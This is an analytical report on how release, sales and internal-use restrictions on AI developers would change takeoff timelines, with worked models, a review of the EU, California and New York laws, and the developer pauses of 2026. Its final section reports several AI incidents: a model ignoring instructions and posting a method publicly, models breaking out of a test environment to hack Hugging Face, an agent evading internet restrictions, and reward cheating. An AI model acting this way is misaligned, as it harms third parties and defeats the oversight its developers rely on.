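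But a company still needs money for chips, whoever controls the votes. Davidson expects that even a leader that puts research first will sell enough AI to make money and attract investment, while other companies specialise in products. Anthropic already sells AI on a large scale. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with the company, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of bills to come, so it can delay some sales for the sake of research but can't give them up for long.

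Competition to release products can also hold research back. OpenAI used less computation for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks the company could have trained GPT-5 on a larger scale, but was unwilling to take the extra time because of market pressure. If a law made every developer wait, none would lose customers by training for longer. An industry-wide release ban might then lead to fewer but larger steps between models, which would each be more sudden for the public.

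### When would the net effect be a slowdown?

The effects through money and chips pull hardest, and in opposite directions. Let $s$ be the share of a developer's chips that serve customers, $K$ the number of chips it would have without a ban, and $K_b$ the number it has under one. Without a ban, research gets $(1-s)K$ chips. Under a sales ban it can have all $K_b$ of them. Research therefore ends up with fewer chips only if

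$$\frac{K_b}{K} < 1-s$$

For Anthropic in early 2026, $1-s$ was about 0.66, counting free users as customers. So the ban would reduce the computing power available for research only if it left the company's total stock of chips more than about 34 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been.

The shortfall could take more than a year to reach 34 percent. Suppose chips already on order keep arriving as planned for a year after the ban begins, and growth of the chip stock then slows from 2.6-fold a year, the rate Kwa assumes until 2029, to twofold. The shortfall would reach 34 percent 31 months after the ban began. If the stock instead stopped growing after the first year, it would reach that level 17 months after the ban began. A developer that ran out of cash sooner, or whose suppliers lost their loans, would reach it earlier.

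A sales ban of less than a year would therefore probably speed up research at a developer with plenty of cash and firm contracts. A similarly short release ban would have hardly any effect if the developer's old models kept selling. But the effect of a ban depends on how long investors expect it to last. If they suspect that a one-year ban will become permanent, they will stop lending at once, and even a short ban could slow research after it ends.

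The effect also depends on whether rivals can still sell. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 150 percent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by only 47 percent from the second to the third. thezvi thinks customers disliked several of its models over that period and that OpenAI's new one was impressive, though seasonal demand may have contributed. A release ban on Anthropic alone would leave it with ageing models for a year instead of a few months. Many of its customers have no long-term contracts, and five of them provide about a quarter of its revenue.

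The money those customers spent would go to rivals, who could use it for research but would also need more chips to serve the new customers. The banned developer could rent its spare chips to those rivals, as SpaceX, which also builds AI models, has done with Anthropic and Google. If nobody may sell AI, that rental income disappears too, because chips are worth much less when there are no customers to serve.

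| | Ban on one developer | Ban on all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Short release ban | Slows its research if customers leave for better models; rivals gain | Close to no effect, since customers have nowhere better to go |
| Short sales ban | Speeds up its research if it has cash and keeps its chips, but it may not win its customers back | Speeds up research at developers with cash; those that live on current sales may fail |
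| Lasting sales ban | Slows its research once the money runs short; progress elsewhere may speed up | Slows research everywhere, as lenders stop paying for new chips |

A lasting ban on all developers releasing new models would either slow research or leave its pace unchanged. Developers would still earn money from their old models, but investors would have little reason to fund training runs for models that nobody could buy. The ban would also have to cover every country, since otherwise customers and investors could turn to developers abroad.

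Two things could prevent the slowdown in the bottom row. A government might pay for the chips, although Leicht expects it would then want to use the AI widely, for example in its armed forces, and would face the same choice between running models and improving them. Or the research feedback loop might become strong enough to keep accelerating on the chips a developer already has. A lasting sales ban would then have to begin early enough for the shortage of money to slow research before that point, even though the ban would give research more chips in its first year or two.

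## What happens in a simulation when deployment, revenue or internal use is restricted?

In a simple takeoff model, a ban on releasing AI doesn't slow research if the developer's funding holds up. Losing revenue adds one to two years to a takeoff that would otherwise last just under five years, and keeping AI out of research adds more than three. But if AI barely speeds up research, money for chips matters far more than whether researchers may use AI.

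Few published forecasts allow a comparison between restricting AI deployment and limiting internal AI research. Modellers who consider regulation tend to add a delay to a finished forecast or assume that regulation slows AI in general.

### How have modellers represented regulation?

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, ask whether AI could raise the growth of the world economy above 30 percent a year. Regulation is the first objection they consider, and they list three forms it could take. Governments could restrict large training runs, and could enforce this for some time on runs above about 10^27 operations because those need so much equipment. They could require human supervision when AI does certain work, for example in courts and hospitals. Or they could use intellectual property law to keep data out of training, which might also make AI harder to sell.

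One of their formulas gives a rough idea of what the rule for courts and hospitals could achieve. Suppose people keep a share $f$ of all tasks and AI does the rest in unlimited quantity. With a plausible value for how easily one task can substitute for another, output rises by a factor of $1/f^2$. Output could still grow 100-fold if a law reserved 10 percent of tasks for people, and fourfold if it reserved half. The formula covers only total output, not AI's effect on research inside a developer.

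Erdil and Besiroglu don't include any of these rules in their equations. They consider training and deployment together and conclude that regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth. Governments would have strong economic and military reasons to allow AI. Better algorithms and cheaper chips would also reduce the equipment needed for training, so enforcement would require more and more surveillance. They compare AI to the machinery of the Industrial Revolution. England tried to keep that machinery to itself by banning machine exports and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out of the country for decades, and England gave up the bans in the 1840s.

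However, they ask whether regulation could hold growth near its historical rate for several decades. A rule that delayed AI by five years would not do that, but it would matter a great deal to someone forecasting takeoff.

*Updating my AI timelines*, a post from late 2022, accounts for regulation by adjusting a model's output. The model gave a median date of 2037 for transformative AI, defined mainly by world growth above 30 percent a year. The post then moves the median to about 2047 to allow for coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes and the chance of being wrong about the whole subject. It estimates that regulation alone would probably cause a delay of 3 to 10 years.

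A commenter replied that the effect depends on what the rules restrict. In the commenter's view, rules against replacing workers would keep AI out of much of the economy but hardly change when AI becomes dangerous, and rules to slow dangerous development would by default be much harder to bring about. The forecaster and the commenter can both be right because they are discussing different milestones. The economy can't grow by 30 percent a year unless businesses use AI widely, so a rule against replacing workers would delay the forecaster's milestone even if research continued at full speed. Neither the post nor the reply has a variable for internal research.

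*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) separates what AI can do from how much businesses use it. Chen models what would happen to the economy if AI replaced well-paid workers faster than new jobs appeared. AI's ability grows at a fixed rate $g_A$. The share of suitable tasks that businesses automate follows an S-shaped curve, and $\kappa$ sets its steepness. Chen treats safety testing and staged releases as changes to $\kappa$, and controls on large training runs as changes to $g_A$.

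At Chen's value of $\kappa$ = 2, businesses go from 10% to 90% of their eventual AI use in 2.2 years. A rule that halved $\kappa$ would lengthen this to 4.4 years, while AI's ability would keep growing at the same rate. Lowering $\kappa$ is a sensible way to represent a release delay that doesn't affect funding. But the model has no variable for internal research, so a user who wants to simulate a restriction on it has to lower $g_A$ and guess by how much.

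In *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* (2026), WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues try to explain where regulation comes from. In their model, advances in AI cause harm, harm makes the public angry, and anger leads to laws that limit further advances. Activists strengthen this process and industry lobbying weakens it. Regulation therefore arises from feedback within the model, whereas in Chen's model it is an exogenous shock. But the main diagram combines better research tools and growing investment in a single loop, and regulation restrains the whole loop. A user can't use that loop to cut off investment while leaving the research tools alone, or the reverse.

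### A model with a setting for internal use

The economist Li Gan has published a model that does have such a setting. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, follows one developer from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The developer divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research, which is research that makes AI more capable. With the values in Gan's scenario, capability $F$ rises from 0 to 1 according to

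$$\dot{F} = \theta \cdot 10^{F}\,(xK)^{0.5}$$

where $K$ is the developer's computing power, $x$ is the share that goes to capability research and $\theta$ is a constant. The factor $10^F$ represents the research feedback loop. It makes research ten times as fast at the end as at the start with the same computing power.

Gan compares six rules for slowing a developer. One, from the AI Futures Project, requires researchers to use an older AI model, such as the one from nine months earlier. This rule lowers $F$ in the equation's factor $10^F$ and does not change the computing power. A rule that customers must get a minimum share of computing power lowers $x$ instead.

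At full speed, Gan's takeoff lasts 18 months. Changing one input at a time gives the following results:

- If researchers may never use anything better than the AI they had at the start, takeoff lasts 30 months.
- If the growth rate of computing power halves, so that it doubles every 12 months instead of every 6, takeoff lasts 22.5 months.
- If the developer moves all its customers' chips to capability research, takeoff lasts 14.6 months.

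In Gan's model, the growth of computing power doesn't depend on sales, so the user has to enter the slower growth by hand. Gan describes the inputs as a scenario, not as estimates, and several come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The assumed tenfold gain in research speed largely explains why restricting internal use has the biggest effect.

### A small worked model

A model simple enough to work by hand makes it easier to see how much depends on that assumption. To get through takeoff, a developer has to raise effective compute 10,000-fold, by Davidson's best guess. This is four orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The number of orders the developer gains in a year is

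$$c + s \cdot m$$

where $c$ is the growth of physical computing power, $s$ is the growth of algorithmic efficiency with human researchers alone and $m$ is the research speed-up.

Let $c$ and $s$ both be 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, a growth factor of about 1.8. Without AI's help, $m$ is 1 and the developer gains half an order a year, so the journey takes 8 years, as in Davidson's toy model. Computing power and algorithms have recently grown about twice as fast. Doubling both $c$ and $s$ would halve every result below and leave the ranking unchanged.

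The speed-up $m$ is 1.3 over the first order, then 1.8, 3 and 6 over the next three. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimated that AI research would go about 1.3 times as fast if AI had automated 20 percent of its cognitive tasks, and about 1.8 times as fast at 40 percent. He meant these as a conservative and a somewhat aggressive guess, both for the start of takeoff, but here they apply one after the other. The values 3 and 6 are assumptions.

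The first order takes 1 / (0.25 + 0.25 × 1.3) = 1.74 years. The others take 1.43, 1.00 and 0.57 years, which makes 4.7 in total. Restrictions change the inputs as follows:

| Case | $c$ | $s$ | $m$ | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freed chips speed up research | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.3 to 6 | 4.2 |
| Baseline, or a release ban with funding intact | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.3 to 6 | 4.7 |
| Lost revenue halves the growth of computing power | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1.3 to 6 | 5.7 |
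| A law caps the research speed-up at 1.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.3 to 1.8 | 6.0 |
| Lost revenue also slows human-only research | 0.125 | 0.20 | 1.3 to 6 | 6.8 |
| No AI in research | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 8.0 |

A release ban is in the same row as the baseline because the formula has no term for customers. The ban affects the date only if it changes how much money or how many chips the developer has, through the routes described in the previous section.

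A sales ban could change both $c$ and $s$. If it halved $c$ and the freed chips raised $s$ to 0.30, the two effects would almost cancel out, and takeoff would last 4.9 years, about as long as without the ban. The developer would, however, rely more on better algorithms and less on new chips.

The cap at 1.8 represents a law that lets researchers keep the AI tools they have but not adopt much better ones. The cap has no effect over the first two orders, because the speed-up is no higher than 1.8 there, and then adds 1.3 years.

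Timing matters just as much for a temporary ban on all internal use. A ban covering only the first year of takeoff delays the end by less than two months, because AI isn't contributing much yet. The same one-year ban delays it by nearly nine months if it begins when one order of magnitude remains.

In the discussion below *Updating my AI timelines*, participants disagreed about taxing AI chips, and one calculated that a global tax of 100 percent would delay AI by only months. Such a tax doubles the price of chips and halves the number a fixed budget buys, which is a one-time loss of 0.3 orders of magnitude. In the model, the developer makes up this loss in about six months at the start of takeoff and in two months near the end. Halving the growth of computing power slows the developer more because the loss increases every year.

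### What if AI hardly speeds up research?

At any given moment, halving $c$ slows the developer's progress by 0.125 orders of magnitude a year, and barring its researchers from using AI slows it by $0.25(m-1)$. The two effects are equal when $m$ is 1.5. Below that, slower growth in computing power has the larger effect, and above it, the ban on internal use does.

The evidence doesn't show whether today's developers are above or below the threshold. The two estimates for Anthropic given earlier, 1.3 and 1.8, fall on either side of it, and both assume a productivity gain that is probably too high.

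The table below shows the same calculation with two weaker feedback loops. In the first, the speed-up rises from 1.3 to 1.8, then 2, then 2.5. In the second, it stays at 1.1.

| Case | $m$ rises to 6 | $m$ rises to 2.5 | $m$ stays at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freed chips speed up research | 4.2 | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| Baseline, or a release ban with funding intact | 4.7 | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| Lost revenue halves the growth of computing power | 5.7 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
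| A law caps the research speed-up at 1.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Lost revenue also slows human-only research | 6.8 | 8.2 | 11.6 |
| No AI in research | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

If $m$ stays at 1.1, banning AI from research delays takeoff by only about five months, while lost revenue delays it by two to four years. A sales ban that discouraged investors would therefore slow such a developer much more than a rule on internal use would. If $m$ rises to 2.5, the more severe loss of revenue still delays takeoff slightly more than a complete ban on internal use does.

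The ranking therefore depends on how strong the feedback loop becomes late in takeoff, which is the hardest part to measure in advance. A forecaster who is unsure about $m$ should run the model with several values, because an average would hide that the ranking changes.

### What does the small model leave out?

In the simulation, the lost revenue reduces $c$ from the first day of the ban. A real developer would keep receiving chips it had already ordered, perhaps for a year or more, so the early part of the delay would come later, or not at all if the ban was short.

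The simulation probably understates the harm from lost revenue because it leaves out some effects. The speed-up $m$ depends only on how far the developer has got, although a developer with fewer chips could also run fewer AI researchers. AI also has no effect on $c$, but in reality it could help chip firms design and build better chips, which a strict ban on deployment would prevent.

The modeled effect of freed chips is probably too large. A developer can stop serving customers only once, but the model gives it a higher $s$ throughout. If investors later stopped paying for new chips, the developer's gain compared with having no ban would shrink.

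The simulation also has no rivals. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a country whose AI is six months behind the leader's. At first, about 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, so slowing the leader slows the follower too. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would catch up in 12 months.

Gan's paper also points to a problem with temporary restrictions. Computing power keeps growing while research is paused, so progress is faster when research resumes. After a 24-month pause by the leader, a follower that had also paused would need only 5.7 months to close the gap. The small model overstates how much of the delay from a pause would last, because each order in it takes the same time whether the developer starts it now or after two years of collecting chips.

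### What happens to AI that a developer may not release?

The baseline and the release ban both take 4.7 years, but they lead to very different economies. In the baseline, the public gets better AI in steps as developers improve it, while under the ban developers accumulate the improvements internally.

If a release ban begins at the start of takeoff and doesn't affect research, then after two years the developer's best system has 15 times the effective compute of the best one on the market. After four years, it has about 680 times as much. If progress had continued at the average pace of the first two years, the gap after four years would have been about 230-fold. The rest of the gap comes from AI speeding up the research.

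A permanent waiting period has a similar effect. If every model must wait a year before release, the public's AI trails by a factor of about 4 in effective compute at the end of the first year and 27 at the end of takeoff. The gap grows because a year of research produces more progress later in takeoff.

In this model, a 680-fold gap in effective compute covers 2.8 of takeoff's four orders of magnitude, so a single release would take businesses from the start of takeoff to well past the middle. The gap doesn't mean that the new system can do 680 times as much work, because effective compute doesn't measure usefulness.

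The economic effects could then come suddenly. Davidson thought this might happen if developers chose to hold back their AI or if only a superhuman system could get past the regulatory barriers. In the second case, he imagined a system that follows its developers' intentions and persuades regulators with honest arguments, for example that wider use would help it cure diseases.

His account of why jobs are hard to automate gives another reason to expect a sudden effect. The tasks in a job depend on each other, so a business that gives a fifth of them to AI must reorganise the rest, which typically takes decades. An AI that can do the whole job requires less reorganisation. Businesses that had no access to AI during a ban might therefore skip the slow stage of partial automation.

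He thought an extreme gap between what AI can do and how much it is used was possible but unlikely. He gave about a 15 percent chance that AI would add less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy before some AI system could take power from humanity. AI could add $3 trillion by doing about 6 percent of cognitive tasks, while he expected a system that dangerous to be able to do more than 60 percent. He considered the 15 percent estimate especially uncertain.

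Adoption could also stay slow after a ban ends, because the obstacles Davidson listed, such as worker resistance and caution about handing over decisions, would remain. Computers and the internet took decades to have a noticeable effect on economic growth. Some people would also find it creepy to let AI make important decisions.

A ban could make some of these problems worse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that outsiders can see little of what a developer's AI can do until the developer deploys it. Before release, businesses would have no chance to test the system, train staff or work out who is responsible for its mistakes. The developer might also lack the chips to serve everyone at first, especially if it had been using chips meant for customers to do research.

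A model of impact therefore needs one variable for the AI that businesses are allowed to use and another for how much they use it. When a ban ends, the first jumps while the second rises gradually. Modellers disagree widely about how fast it rises. Davidson guesses that going from 20 percent of tasks to more than 95 percent would take ten years. On an S-shaped curve like Chen's, that corresponds to a $\kappa$ of about 0.43. Chen uses 2, which would make the same increase take just over two years.

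### Which variable should each policy change?

A forecaster adding a law to a takeoff model has to decide which inputs the law changes. This is simplest for a ban on internal use, which lowers $m$. If researchers may not use AI at all, $m$ falls to 1. If the law covers only new models, $m$ stays at the level the last permitted model allows.

Liability is harder to model because it works through many separate decisions. A liability law makes developers or their customers pay for harm that AI causes, which raises the cost of using AI. In Chen's model, a business gives a task to AI if that is cheaper than paying a worker. If AI can do a task for $20 and a worker costs $100, an expected liability above $80 would make the worker cheaper. The forecaster should therefore lower the share of tasks that businesses automate, and then estimate whether the lost sales reduce $c$. Liability would lower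 $m$ only if the developer also had to pay for harm from its own internal use and became more cautious as a result.

A cap on research compute reduces $c$ directly. How much it reduces $s$ depends on how much compute researchers need to find better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) counts how many past innovations would have been possible under various caps on hardware or on total operations in a given period. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, which suggests a large cut to $c$ and a smaller one to $s$. However, the count covers only past innovations, and later ones may require larger experiments.

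In the small model, a cap that stopped all growth in computing power would set $c$ to zero. Takeoff would then last 7.3 years if $s$ stayed at 0.25, and 9.1 years if it fell to 0.20. That 9.1 years is longer than the 8 years under a complete ban on AI in research, even though the speed-up still rises to 6.

| Policy | What to change | What to leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Release delay | The time between the developer finishing a model and the public getting it | $c$, $s$ and $m$, as long as old models keep selling and investors keep paying |
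| Liability cost | The share of tasks that businesses automate, and $c$ if sales fall | $m$, unless the law also covers harm from internal use |
| Lost revenue | $c$, after the chips on order have arrived, and $s$ if the developer has to cut staff or experiments | $m$, unless the developer has too few chips to run its AI researchers |
| Cap on research compute | $c$, and $s$ by a smaller amount | The public's access to existing models |
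| Ban on internal use | $m$, down to 1 or to the level the permitted models allow | $c$, $s$ and sales of existing models |

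## What do the laws and company pauses of 2025 and 2026 restrict?

Most duties in the AI laws that passed or took effect in 2025 apply to the release of models. For internal use, the laws mainly require developers to assess and report risks, so forecasters have little reason to lower the research speed-up in a takeoff model because of them. Developers set tighter limits on research themselves. After a series of security incidents in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their own training and internal use, usually for days or weeks.

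### When does EU law cover a developer's own use of AI?

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared how the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act treat AI that developers use only internally. They found that it is often unclear when the laws cover internal use, that developers have to show compliance at set times although internal systems change continuously, and that regulators have few ways to find out which internal systems exist.

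The EU AI Act applies when a company places an AI system on the market or puts it into service. Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use". Kwon and Casper read this to mean that a developer that gives its engineers in the EU an AI research agent must follow the Act, even if no customer ever uses the agent.

One of two exemptions that could still matter is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a system into service. Kwon and Casper think this exemption covers work on an unfinished system and ends once staff start using it for real work.

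Article 2(6) excludes systems that a company develops and uses for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Kwon and Casper, relying on a legal analysis by Matteo Pistillo, take this to mean systems such as a model that safety researchers train to misbehave so that they can study it. An agent that speeds up work on the next commercial model shouldn't qualify, because that work is product development. A developer could argue that AI research is science, whoever funds it, but the word "sole" makes this hard to argue for a model that the company also sells. Kwon and Casper warn, however, that key boundaries of the Act remain untested.

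The Act has separate duties for general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. These duties start when a developer places a model on the market, and the article that sets the Act's scope doesn't mention putting such a model into service. A model used only inside the company might therefore not be covered. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, makes this less likely. It provides that a model should count as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Engineers rarely use a model without connecting it to tools, code and servers, which makes it part of a system, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act covers most models in regular internal use. The weakness of this argument is that recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but don't create duties.

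Kwon and Casper's conclusion also fits poorly with another of their findings. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The Code requires a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results when the developer places the model on the market. For a purely internal system, Kwon and Casper say, regulators mainly get a "high-level description" of the developer's safety procedures. But if Recital 97 treats an internal model as placed on the market, the developer should have to write the detailed report for that model too.

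Besides producing documents, developers that sign the code must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models, throughout a model's life, including during development. However, each developer defines its own risk levels and decides which risks are acceptable, so it could judge internal use safer than public release and take weaker precautions for it.

### What do California and New York require?

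Stix and colleagues found that "deploy" in most legal texts could be read to include internal use. SB 53, which became law in September 2025, and the RAISE Act, which followed in December, rule out that reading by defining deployment as making a model available to a third party. A developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new model, but not before its own researchers start using it.

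Both laws cover internal use in separate, nearly identical provisions. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review their risk assessments before they deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Every quarter, they must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

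Neither law defines "extensively" or sets a threshold, such as a number of users or hours or an amount of computation, so the developer has to decide when a trial becomes extensive use. This hardly matters for established research agents such as OpenAI's, which are used extensively by any ordinary standard. It matters more for a new model in its first weeks, when a few researchers are trying it out and nobody outside the company knows it exists.

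The version of a model that staff use may also differ from the one customers get. According to Kwon and Casper, developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. They may also let a model read the company's code, change experimental code and start training runs. A developer's transparency report for a release can therefore describe a system with more safeguards and less access than the one doing the developer's research.

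### Which duties actually limit what a developer may do?

A developer can meet most of these requirements without changing how it does research.

| Law | What the developer must report about internal use | What the developer may not do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with the Code of Practice | A general description of its safety procedures, and serious incidents | Leave systemic risks above the level it has itself defined as acceptable |
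| California's SB 53 | Quarterly risk summaries, and critical safety incidents within 15 days | Use a model extensively without reviewing its own risk assessment |
| New York's RAISE Act | Quarterly risk summaries, and critical safety incidents within 72 hours | The same, and develop or operate a frontier model in New York without registering |

The state laws require a developer to review its risk assessment before extensive internal use, but they let the developer decide whether to proceed. A developer can likewise choose to release a model once it has published its transparency report. Neither law imposes anything like the hypothetical year-long waiting period described at the beginning. A forecaster should therefore leave $c$, $s$ and $m$ in the small model unchanged for both laws and should not add a long release delay.

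The EU code could lower $m$ somewhat, for example if a developer decided that a research agent was too risky to run without close supervision. Since the developer sets the threshold, the effect would vary by company and could be zero.

Reporting could slow research indirectly. A company that has to describe its internal risks every three months may become more careful, and regulators who read the summaries may ask for stricter laws. A forecaster can include either effect as a separate guess about how people will respond to the reports.

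These laws are consistent with Davidson's 2023 guess that regulators would regulate AI research less strictly than the rest of the economy. But they are a weak test of it, because they put few limits on either AI research or the release of frontier models.

### What can regulators find out?

Kwon and Casper describe a system that its developer assesses in January. In February, engineers train it further every day, connect it to new tools and change how they use it. By March the system may do much more than it could in January, but if the developer considered each change too small to matter, it has had nothing to disclose. Both state laws let the developer set the criteria for which changes require new disclosures.

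A quarterly summary would still be due, but AI could advance a lot between summaries during a takeoff. At the twelvefold annual growth in effective compute used earlier, a developer's best model at the end of a quarter could have 1.9 times the effective compute of its best model at the start. If growth sped up to a hundredfold a year, the factor would be 3.2.

The EU code requires a developer to reassess a model and update its report when the model's abilities change materially, for instance because it can use more tools or more computing power. This suits internal systems better than fixed dates would, but the developer again decides which changes are material.

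Regulators also can't easily check what developers tell them. When a company releases a model, users, researchers and competitors find and publish its faults. An internal model has no outside users, so regulators depend on what the company reports. California and New York require summaries, not the underlying test results, and neither law provides an independent way to verify the summaries.

New York requires large developers to register and to renew their registration every two years, so the state knows which companies to ask, but the register doesn't list their internal systems. California has no register. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report concerns, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for such reports. Kwon and Casper point out that these employees still have to recognise a problem and risk their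 careers to report it.

US nuclear inspectors, by contrast, work inside the plants and can see monitoring data in real time. OpenAI has called for an update to SB 53 that would require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation.

### What did OpenAI and Anthropic pause?

One of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 restricted only internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model that can work on its own for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI had not anticipated in its tests, and OpenAI withdrew access. It restored limited access several weeks before publishing the post, after adding a monitor that follows a whole task and can interrupt it. OpenAI did not say how long staff went without the model.

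This model could contribute to AI research. In an internal test, it found a better way to train the small language model in the NanoGPT speedrun. It posted the method on the contest's public page, although OpenAI had told it not to, and six later record entries cited it. Keeping a model off the market therefore doesn't guarantee that its discoveries stay inside the company.

The next restriction was much broader. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the lab immediately barred frontier models in its research clusters from any work in which they could run code or use tools with internet access. Research agents can't carry out experiments without running code, so in those clusters the restriction was close to the small model's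 ban on internal use. OpenAI restored a limited way to run code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed each type of work separately.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error to earn rewards. The pause restricted the models' training, not their release. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI continued its other research and its work on customer products.

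OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run did not restart until August 28, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI placed further limits on Astra, the model it was preparing for release. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest level of hacking ability. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and much of that work was still on hold on August 18. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first, so research on making Astra more capable probably waited longer.

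None of this stopped AI research at OpenAI. The company counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, when the largest run and much of the Astra work were on hold.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on August 19 that Anthropic at first said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Twelve days later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is the simulated setting in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. Fortune (2026) reported in September that both companies saw these environments as a source of their problems, because a model can learn to earn rewards by cheating or causing harm.

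OpenAI's September pause covered training and internal use. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and used a public chatbot. The company stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and using them with tools. It also decided not to resume training the model involved.

Reports differ on how long this pause lasted. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts 11 days up to October 1, when reinforcement learning and internal use resumed. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*, reports that OpenAI made the decision to pause on Friday, September 25, six days before October 1. Both can be right if OpenAI stopped the affected training run on September 20 and extended the halt to its other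 leading models on September 25.

OpenAI did not announce the restart until October 23. For three weeks, outsiders who relied on its announcements would have thought its most capable models were still on hold. This is the information problem that Kwon and Casper describe, and it arose even though OpenAI was publishing more about its internal work than any of these laws required.

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, still lists the model as withheld. Withholding a release doesn't prevent a developer from training the model further or using what it learned in the next one.

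| Decision in 2026 | What it restricted | How long | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws its long-horizon model | Internal use of one model | Not published | Internal use of other models |
| OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack | Internal use that involved running code or internet tools in research clusters | Not published; limited use returned "fairly quickly" | Frontier models without those abilities |
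| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning | Training of its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | Other research and work on products |
| OpenAI delays its largest run | Training | Until August 28; start not published | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI pauses Astra work that is not secure enough | Training, evaluation and internal use of one model | From August 7; much of it still on hold on August 18 | Astra work that met the requirements |
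| Anthropic pauses higher-risk environments | Training | Several weeks | Training in other environments |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 6 or 11 days | Less capable models, and use without tools |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Still withheld on November 18 | Sales of earlier models |

### How much did the pauses slow research?

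OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no figure, and no public measurement separates the effect of any of these pauses from the effects of other events at the companies. OpenAI also had a reason to emphasise the cost and delays, since accepting them makes a company look serious about safety.

The small model gives a rough idea of the possible delay. Suppose the September pause lasted 11 days and researchers kept working with the same chips but without AI. At the start of takeoff, when the speed-up is 1.3, that would delay progress by about a day and a half. Near the end, when the speed-up is 6, the delay would be about eight days. If the pause instead stopped all research, the delay would be 11 days at any stage. The real pause was somewhere in between, because it stopped both the training and the use of the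 best models but let other work continue. Engineers may also have lost time afterwards if they had to rebuild their experiments for the new security rules.

Delays this short are hard to see from outside. At twelvefold annual growth, a developer that stopped all research for two weeks would end up with about 9 percent less effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that tripling efficiency adds 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If tripling effective compute adds the same amount, the two lost weeks would lower a model's score by about 0.6 points, too little for anyone to tell from the score of OpenAI's next model whether the pause had mattered.

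OpenAI's internal records might show more, but other changes would complicate the comparison. The company's computing power was growing over the same months. Chips freed by a paused training run could have gone to other experiments, much as a sales ban would free the chips that serve customers. Researchers whose agents were unavailable could also have moved to other projects, so one team might have slowed down while another sped up.

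OpenAI restarted its research workloads separately, so in principle one could compare teams that got their agents back early with teams that were still waiting, using the counts of experiments and agent-workdays that the company already keeps. But OpenAI didn't choose the order at random. Safety and alignment work came first for Astra, so part of any difference between early and late teams could come from the kind of research they do.

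Even a good measurement would not directly show the effect of a law. A company that pauses voluntarily can limit its losses by choosing which work to stop and exempting projects it considers urgent, which a legal ban might not allow. But the pauses of 2026 were also emergencies, and a developer that knew of a ban months ahead could prepare by finishing important runs first and assigning more human researchers to the work. It might then lose less per day than OpenAI did.

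The pauses show that a developer can restrict internal use separately from release. OpenAI took its long-horizon model away from staff and stopped research agents from running code, but kept working on products for customers.

### What changed after training resumed?

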